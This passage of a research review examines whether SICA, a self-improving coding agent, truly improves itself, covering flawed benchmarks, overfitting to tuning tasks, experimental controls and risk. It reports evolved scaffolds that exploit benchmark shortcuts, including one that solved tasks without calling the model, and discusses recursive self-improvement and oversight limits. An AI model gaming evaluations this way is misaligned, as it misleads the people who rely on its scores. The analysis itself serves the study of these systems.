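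However, the parent-score method used most of its test budget to fit a formula on 96 trial edits, leaving enough for only 24 further versions on Polyglot. HGM's rule produced 144 on the same budget, so it may have won because it tried more edits. SICA's rule probably misses some good lines of descent, but nobody has measured how much this hurts SICA's own results.

### SWE-bench Verified after the 2026 audit

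SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing since SICA's experiment. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). These make up at least 16% of the full benchmark, and tasks outside the audit may also be flawed.

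Some tests were too narrow. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, though the task description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't request.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks or answers in training (contamination). It used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each task, and all three reproduced some of the original fixes or exact details of the task text. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

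Contamination alone can't explain SICA's rise in score, because its models were frozen. Any fixes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had memorized were already in its weights at iteration 0. Contamination could still affect the size of the gain. Suppose the model has partly memorized a fix, but the starting agent runs out of time before it can write it. A faster editing tool would let the agent finish that task, but it would help less with a bug that wasn't in the model's training data. So the before-and-after comparison is still fair for these 50 tasks, but it may overstate the gain on private or recent code.

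Flawed tests probably have the opposite effect. If 16% of the tasks were impossible to pass, every version of SICA would fail about eight of its 50. Excluding those eight would change the rise from 17% to 53% into one from about 20% to 63%. This adjustment is rough because models sometimes pass flawed tests, whether or not they have memorized the solutions.

Comparisons between different models are even less reliable. GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have seen different tasks in training, so SICA's scores of 53% with one and 50% with the other don't show which setup was better.

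Changing benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) notes that by July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. The benchmark's maintainers released a second version in September.

Ding, Tong and colleagues also checked whether the tests grade the same answer consistently. They took 1,929 saved results from DGM's archive and reran the tests on each answer several times. Only two results varied between identical reruns, and 23 differed from the original result. DGM's best agent stayed the same. Most of the randomness in such experiments therefore seems to come from the agent's attempt, so money for a repeat is better spent on new attempts than on regrading old answers.

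### Gains on tuning tasks and on other tasks

The tasks that guide the edits are the tuning tasks. For SICA, these include the same 50 SWE-bench tasks that produced its headline score. A 2026 experiment shows why this matters. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran DGM and HGM three times each with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro for tuning. They then tested the final agents on two other benchmarks:

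| Method | SWE-bench Pro (tuning tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

DGM gained about 27 points on the tuning tasks and HGM about 28, but both gained almost nothing elsewhere. ELITE, Ren and colleagues' own method, produces several edits of the same parent, reads their code and combines the parts that work together, without using benchmark scores. It did nearly as well as DGM and HGM on the Pro tasks and better on the others.

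The experiment also included a variant that tested seven edited versions in each round and kept the top scorer. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, the highest score in the experiment, but only 62.0% on Polyglot, below the initial agent. These scores come from one run, and the benchmarks aren't large enough for small differences to matter. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, DGM and HGM carried over part of their gains, but a large gain on tuning tasks does not necessarily extend to other tasks.

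This weakens the earlier argument that SICA's edits are general enough to suit tasks beyond its own 50, because DGM and HGM also edit general coding agents.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, go further and divide a gain into three parts. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) If S is the score on the tuning tasks, the parts are:

- Extra computation = S(initial agent with the new agent's budget) − S(initial agent)
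- Overfitting = S(new agent) − S(new agent without its shortcuts)
- Remainder = total gain − the other two parts

A shortcut is anything that exploits a pattern in the benchmark. In one household game, the scaffold evolved for a small model contained a list of where objects usually are and solved every tuning task without ever calling the model. On average across 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

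On SWE-bench, overfitting and extra computation explained 46% of the gain in one of the five significant cases, 6% in another and none in the other three. But in two of those three, the new scaffold did worse than the initial one on held-out tasks. The analysis can remove only the shortcuts it finds, so a large remaining gain doesn't prove a general improvement.

By this method, extra computation can't explain much of the rise in SICA's score, because iteration 15 cost less per problem than the starting agent and so had no larger budget for the starting agent to match. It is still unclear whether overfitting explains the rise.

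The search cost $7,000, which raises the question of whether repeated attempts at each task would be a better use of the budget. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared scaffold editing with repeated attempts in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They tested three models on 89 command-line tasks and gave each method five rounds. When the methods could use the tests for feedback, the original scaffold solved 67.6% of the tasks in one attempt, and the edited scaffold solved 69.7%. Picking a successful attempt out of five with the original scaffold solved 82.0%.

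This comparison favors repeated attempts because it picks the answer to each task using that task's own tests. A programmer with a new bug often has no such tests. Without tests, the gap was smaller: repeated attempts scored 72.3% and the edited scaffold scored 67.4%. An improved scaffold can also be used on thousands of later tasks without further search. Repeated attempts are therefore a useful baseline for SICA, but a scaffold that works on new tasks could be more useful even if it scores lower on the tuning tasks.

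### Designing a sound repeat

A repeat should use two starting agents. Starting from SICA's original agent would show whether the 36-point rise recurs, and starting from a competent one that can already make partial edits would show how much self-editing adds once the obvious gaps are gone. Ren and colleagues tried something similar with ELITE, using Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent. The score on the Pro tuning tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, and the scores on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot rose by 8 and 6 points. This suggests that a good starting agent can still be improved, at least with a different method from SICA's and a strong model.

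Every version needs the same time limit, long enough that slow editing doesn't decide most results. Testing the first and last versions with both five minutes and one hour per task would separate the benefit of speed from other gains. The model and the scoring code should stay fixed.

The held-out tasks should come from different repositories than the tuning tasks, preferably from bugs reported after the model was trained. They also shouldn't be too hard for the model. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a frozen model gained 15 to 39 points on several text games of moderate difficulty but nothing on a much harder one.

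*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) is a good template for the scoring. Its experiments have ten independent runs per condition, each with 15 iterations. After a run ends, a separate program scores the saved version from every iteration on held-out data. Scripts also check the starting files for leaked answers. For SICA, the researchers would need to name the final version before seeing the held-out scores, so that they can't pick one that scored well by chance.

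The number of held-out tasks depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. For two versions that solve about half the tasks, the usual formula is:

n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

Here n is the number of tasks per version and d is the true difference, written as a fraction. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a 10-point gain, n = 3.925 / 0.01, or nearly 400 tasks per version. The same formula gives:

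| Tasks per version | Difference that the test reliably detects |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 60 | 26 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 200 | 14 points |
| 392 | 10 points |
| 500 | 9 points |

Fifty tasks are enough to detect SICA's main reported improvement, but too few to detect the apparent 10-point gain from its AST locator. Reliably detecting the 7-point gap between HGM and SICA would take nearly 900 tasks, more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

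These figures assume that the two scores come from separate samples. If both versions attempt the same tasks and disagree on only a quarter of them, about 200 tasks are enough to detect a 10-point difference. Several attempts at each task would reduce the noise further. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend both repeated attempts and a calculation like this one before the experiment.

More tasks can't replace more runs, because results also vary from run to run. In Darzi and colleagues' study, the parent-score method's final scores on Polyglot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points across runs. With that much variation, three runs per method are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, and 12 runs are enough to detect about 5. SICA's runs could vary more, because early ideas influence each run.

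The researchers could then do the removal experiment described earlier on late versions from several runs, taking out one change at a time and scoring the result on the held-out tasks. To test whether self-editing itself contributes anything, they would need separate runs in which the starting agent makes every edit.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it was in 2025. Ren and colleagues spent about $45 on a DGM run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash that included 810 task attempts. At that rate, a run the size of SICA's main one, with roughly 3,500 attempts, might cost about $200. A dozen such runs would cost about a third as much as SICA's main run did.

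## Judging whether SICA is recursive self-improvement

SICA edits its own code and its scores rose, but recursive self-improvement also requires those gains to help produce further gains. Papers from 2026 differ on how much of this effect a system has to demonstrate.

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, sets a fairly low bar. The paper is a company's design proposal with no experiments, but its definition is clear. It writes an improvement step as:

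A′ = I(A, D, B)

Here A is the agent, D is its recorded experience, B is a limited budget, and I is the improvement operator, the procedure that turns the old agent into the new one. The process is recursive if the changes it keeps alter I. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses nearly the same test, which is whether a change the system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement.

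Both definitions require only a change, so an edit that made SICA worse at editing itself would also alter I. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires the improvements from one cycle to add to the capacity for further improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use three levels that Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. A system at the lowest level changes its code without necessarily improving. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. The strong form improves the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues place almost all current language-model agents at the weak level and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

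Five criteria cover these definitions:

| Criterion | Result for SICA | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system edits the code that does the editing | Met | One program does both jobs |
| Edited versions make later edits | Met when selected | Edited versions probably made 14 of the 15 edits |
| Measured ability rises | Met on the tasks used for selection, untested on held-out tasks | SWE-bench subset rose from 17% to 51% at iteration 15 |
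| Gains make later gains larger or cheaper | Not shown | No measurements of the improvement steps and no control |
| The process runs without people or fixed outside parts | Partly met | SICA chooses and writes its edits, but the model, loop and tasks are fixed |

### Self-editing and higher scores

Robeyns and colleagues call SICA "fully self-improving" because it edits itself and can change all of its own Python code. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, the meta-agent could rewrite only one function of a separate agent. The label accurately describes SICA's structure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, also treats scaffold editing as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

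Edited versions did most of the editing too. In the reconstruction from approximate utilities, the starting agent made only the first edit.

Yang argues that the benchmark gains of SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) don't by themselves establish improvement outside the tested tasks. There is some direct evidence of such improvement for DGM. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took the best agent from a run on SWE-bench Verified and tested it on Polyglot, which that run had not used. It scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. In the other direction, the best agent from a Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. Ren and colleagues later found almost no such carry-over in DGM runs with one model and partial carry-over with another, so one system's success on new tasks is a poor guide to another's, and SICA would need its own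 test.

### Whether gains help produce later gains

Robeyns and colleagues built SICA partly because better coding skills might help with later improvement steps, with the gains "hopefully compounding", but they don't claim to have measured this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues make a similar assumption about DGM. The weak correlations in the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* paper suggest that coding skill and skill at self-improvement are only loosely connected, though that evidence is limited.

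It is at least plausible that a good editing tool could save a useful amount of time in an improvement step. In the published log of one step, the agent used `diff_patch_edit` at least four times, where the starting agent would have needed a shell command or a complete overwrite. At the speed assumed earlier, overwriting a 300-line file four times would have taken the model about 200 seconds in total. The whole step took 617.5 seconds.

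Cheaper edits could save very little money, because testing accounts for nearly all the cost of a run. Even if a typical edit cost six times as much as the logged one, making every edit free would cut the cost of the run by less than a tenth. To make later gains much cheaper, SICA would have to produce fewer bad edits or reduce the cost of testing.

Testing became about 5% cheaper per problem between the first four versions and the last seven, so in a literal sense earlier gains made later steps cheaper. But a saving this small hardly compounds. It also comes from the agent under test, so it would have occurred even if a separate, fixed meta-agent had made all the edits.

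The quality of the edits matters more, and the paper has no direct measure of it. It doesn't report how long each improvement step took or how often a step succeeded. The approximate utilities allow a rough substitute, which is to count the edits that produced a new best version:

| New versions | Edits that produced a new best | Rise in the best utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2 of 5 | 0.007 |
| 6–10 | 3 of 5 | 0.067 |
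| 11–15 | 2 of 5 | 0.012 |

Progress was slow, then fast, then slow again. This pattern fits the early editing tools helping SICA make better changes until it ran short of room to improve. It fits equally well with SICA happening to find two or three good changes in the middle of the run. The success rate barely changed, and five edits per row are far too few to detect a trend.

The SWE-bench scores don't accelerate either. They rise about 16 points between the first two levels and 12 between the last two. This doesn't rule out compounding, because an agent tends to solve the easiest tasks first, so it could get better at editing its own code while its score rises more slowly.

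The kind of change SICA made is a stronger reason for doubt. Its main difficulty was coming up with good ideas, yet none of the 14 listed changes targeted how it analyzes the archive or chooses what to do next. Better editing and search tools help the agent carry out an idea, but they probably do little to stop it from proposing a fifth variation on shorter diffs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that changing one component need not improve a system's overall research ability.

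### The control that is missing

The clearest test is the comparison suggested at the start, in which the starting agent makes every edit. The rest of the loop stays the same, including the archive, the tests and the rule for choosing which version to build on. Only one line changes:

```
SICA:     new = best.edit(copy of best)
Control:  new = agent[0].edit(copy of best)
```

In the control, gains still accumulate in the code. If iteration 1 adds a smart editor, later versions inherit it and can use it on the benchmarks. But the starting agent still writes those later versions, and it edits files by overwriting them whole.

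If the control fell behind, that would be evidence that earlier gains help produce later ones. A rising score alone can't show this, because the control's score would probably rise too.

### The fixed editor in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran this control for DGM. Their SWE-bench experiment used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as SICA, and its starting agent was similarly limited. It had a command line and a file tool that could only view or overwrite whole files. Each run made 80 new agents.

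DGM normally gives every working version some chance of becoming a parent, unless its score is already perfect. The chance is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here, s is the version's score as a fraction, and n is the number of working children it has. A version that scores 40% and has no children gets a weight of 0.27. One that scores 50% but has three working children gets 0.125, so DGM is about twice as likely to pick the lower-scoring version. SICA would always pick the higher-scoring one if cost and time were equal.

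The researchers also tested a "greedy" variant that always edits the top scorer, which they describe as a copy of SICA's approach. Together, the results fill three of the four cells in this table:

| | Edited versions make the edits | Starting agent makes every edit |
|---|---|---|
| DGM's selection rule | SWE-bench 50.0%, Polyglot 38.0% | SWE-bench 39.0%, Polyglot 28.0% |
| Always the top scorer | SWE-bench 39.7%, Polyglot 30.0% | Not reported |

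With DGM's selection rule, the fixed editor did worse than DGM on both benchmarks. DGM started at 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on the Polyglot subset. The fixed editor produced 19 of the 30 points DGM gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 it gained on the Polyglot subset, so roughly three fifths of the gain was possible without improving the editor.

The remaining difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain. DGM tests promising agents on up to 200 SWE-bench tasks. If both final scores came from 200 tasks, the 95% interval for the 11-point gap would run from about 1 to 21 points. Fewer tasks would make it wider. On Polyglot, three full DGM runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so even the lowest must have reached about 38%, or 10 points above the control. But the paper gives only one score for the control, so we can't tell how much the control's score varies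 between runs.

DGM also provides something closer to a success rate for edits. In the full system, 41 of 80 new agents (51.3%) could still do basic code editing, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the starting agent made every edit. Better editors may produce fewer broken agents. However, the share was also 32.5% in a variant where edited agents made the edits but the system discarded the archive and always built on the latest working version. The quality of the code being edited must also matter, since changing a fragile agent is likely to produce another fragile one.

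A run of the full DGM on SWE-bench also cost more than a control run, about $22,000 compared with about $10,000, although both made 80 edits. Agents that pass the first tests get more testing, and better agents cost more to run. The control might have narrowed the gap with an equal budget, but its gains tapered off early in the run.

### Why DGM's answer doesn't settle the question for SICA

The table lacks the result that matters most for SICA, the score of a fixed editor with SICA's selection rule, which nobody has published. With that rule, self-editing reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, only slightly above what a fixed editor achieved with DGM's rule. If a fixed editor with SICA's rule also scored about 39% on SWE-bench, self-editing would have added almost nothing under that rule, whereas a score of 30% would mean it added a lot.

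DGM's agents also have a narrower job than SICA's. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of a failed task and proposes the next change, and the coding agent only carries it out. o1's prompt includes the benchmark's hidden tests, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no sign that DGM had built solutions to particular tests into its code. SICA's agent has to find its own ideas in the archive. Improved agents might therefore help SICA more than DGM if they choose better changes, or less if poor ideas keep them from benefiting from better tools.

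SICA's run may also have been too short for improved editors to outperform a fixed one. It made only 15 edits, and DGM's fixed editor made progress in the early iterations before it leveled off.

DGM's control also has a problem, because its fixed editor had to use an obviously poor file tool for all 80 edits. The result is good evidence that repairing a poor editor helps, but a competent hand-built editor might have done as well as the full system. A control for SICA should therefore include two fixed editors, the starting agent and one with a reliable tool for partial edits. It would also need many more steps, about 100 edits per condition by the formula used earlier, to reliably detect a difference in success rates as large as DGM's.

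### Measuring the ability to improve

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the control in *Hyperagents*, with five runs per method. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent and a meta-agent, and it can edit both. The meta-agent chooses and makes the changes, so in this respect a hyperagent is closer to SICA than DGM is. In the control, the initial meta-agent made every edit.

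The tasks were outside ordinary coding. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robotics, it wrote the reward function, a scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. The runs used a walking task for tuning, and the final test was a different task in which the robot had to raise its body as high as possible. After 100 iterations, the median test scores were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

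| | Initial agent | Fixed meta-agent | Editable meta-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) |
| Robotics | 0.060 | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

The editable meta-agent did significantly better in both cases. Its gain in paper review looks larger than it was, because the initial agent scored zero only for not answering in the required format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning that format. SICA's low starting score exaggerates its gain in a similar way.

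The researchers then measured the ability to improve directly. Their measure, imp@k, holds a meta-agent M fixed and lets it make up to k new task agents, starting from a task agent A:

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A

They took hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs and gave them a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. With k = 50, the results were:

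| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta-agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The meta-agents had never worked on mathematics grading, yet transferring the meta-agent alone brought nearly the whole benefit. This is much better evidence that a system has become better at making improvements than a rising benchmark score is. But the initial task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so a meta-agent that had learned to fix formats would have had a large advantage. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the benefit to more general additions, such as a record of which changes had worked and a memory of earlier ideas and mistakes.

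They also tested whether this head start compounded. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading, with the meta-agent free to keep changing, runs from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 and runs from the initial agent reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents were much better at improving other agents at the start, but the runs from the initial agent had nearly caught up by the end. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

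These results are difficult to apply to SICA. The most useful things the hyperagents developed, a performance record and a memory, resemble the archive and change log that SICA had from the start. A fixed SICA editor would therefore already have some of the advantages that the hyperagents had to develop, so the gap between fixed and improving editors could be smaller in SICA.

The same measure would work well for SICA. Researchers could give the agents from iterations 0 and 12 the same code and archive, let each make a set of separate edits, and compare the resulting agents on held-out tasks. That would test whether SICA had become a better editor without repeating the entire run. Recording the time and cost of each edit would also show whether its tools made the work faster or cheaper.

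### Fixed parts and the limits of a frozen model

SICA needs less human help than most software. Once the main run started, the agent chose and wrote the changes to its own code. But people chose the language models, wrote the loop and the utility formula, and selected the benchmarks.

DGM and the main hyperagent experiments also use fixed rules for testing agents and selecting parents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which uses a fixed outside test, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system can also change the criteria for improvement. SICA's main run is bounded self-refinement. A system that changed its own criteria would better satisfy the demand for independence, but researchers would have more trouble telling whether it had improved.

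The frozen model is a more serious constraint. A scaffold can give the model better information, break a task into parts and check the answers, but it can't change how the model responds to a given text. Once the scaffold has fixed the avoidable failures, the remaining ones increasingly depend on the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's capabilities limit DGM, and the same reasoning applies to SICA.

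Their tests with another model suggest that the limit depends on both parts. They replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and made no further edits:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Scaffold from the DGM run | 50.0% | 59.5% |

The newer model did not improve the score with the poor scaffold but added 9.5 points with the improved one, which is close to the smallest difference detectable with 200 tasks. The scaffold was probably the main obstacle at the start, and the model became more important later. The limit set by the model can therefore be far above the starting score, and a stronger model can raise it.

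Zhang, Yuan and Zhang make a more theoretical argument. They start from John von Neumann's idea that a machine needs a certain minimum complexity to build another machine as complex as itself. His self-reproducing machine contained a description of its own structure. By analogy, they propose that a system can improve itself fully autonomously only if it has a sufficiently complete description of the part it is improving and can use that description to predict the effects of its changes. They present this requirement as a hypothesis, and no experiment has established it. SICA can read its scaffold's source code but has no access to its models' weights.

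A ceiling would not prevent recursive self-improvement in the ordinary sense. SICA's gains could help produce further gains for ten or twenty steps, with improvement stopping only when the model became the main obstacle. The frozen model is a good argument against unlimited improvement, but it doesn't show whether SICA's early gains compounded.

### What the authors think about the risks

Robeyns and colleagues also believe that scaffold-only systems have limits. They cite their mathematics and science experiment, but it is limited evidence for a general ceiling because o3-mini left little room for improvement. They say SICA hadn't exhausted its benchmarks in the main run, although they expect future systems to run out of things to learn from a fixed set of tasks.

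*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* reports no significant direct harm to society from this work, but says the risks would likely be higher if a system updated its model's weights as well as its scaffold. Such a system could improve beyond the limit set by a frozen model, and the paper says human observation alone would not be an adequate safeguard for it.

As a direction for further work, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* suggests training the model to use its new tools after each iteration, so that the model and scaffold improve together. It cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent whose discoveries may speed up the training of the model it runs on. Training SICA's model this way would remove one of the paper's main reasons for considering SICA relatively safe, and the paper says it would require further safety research.
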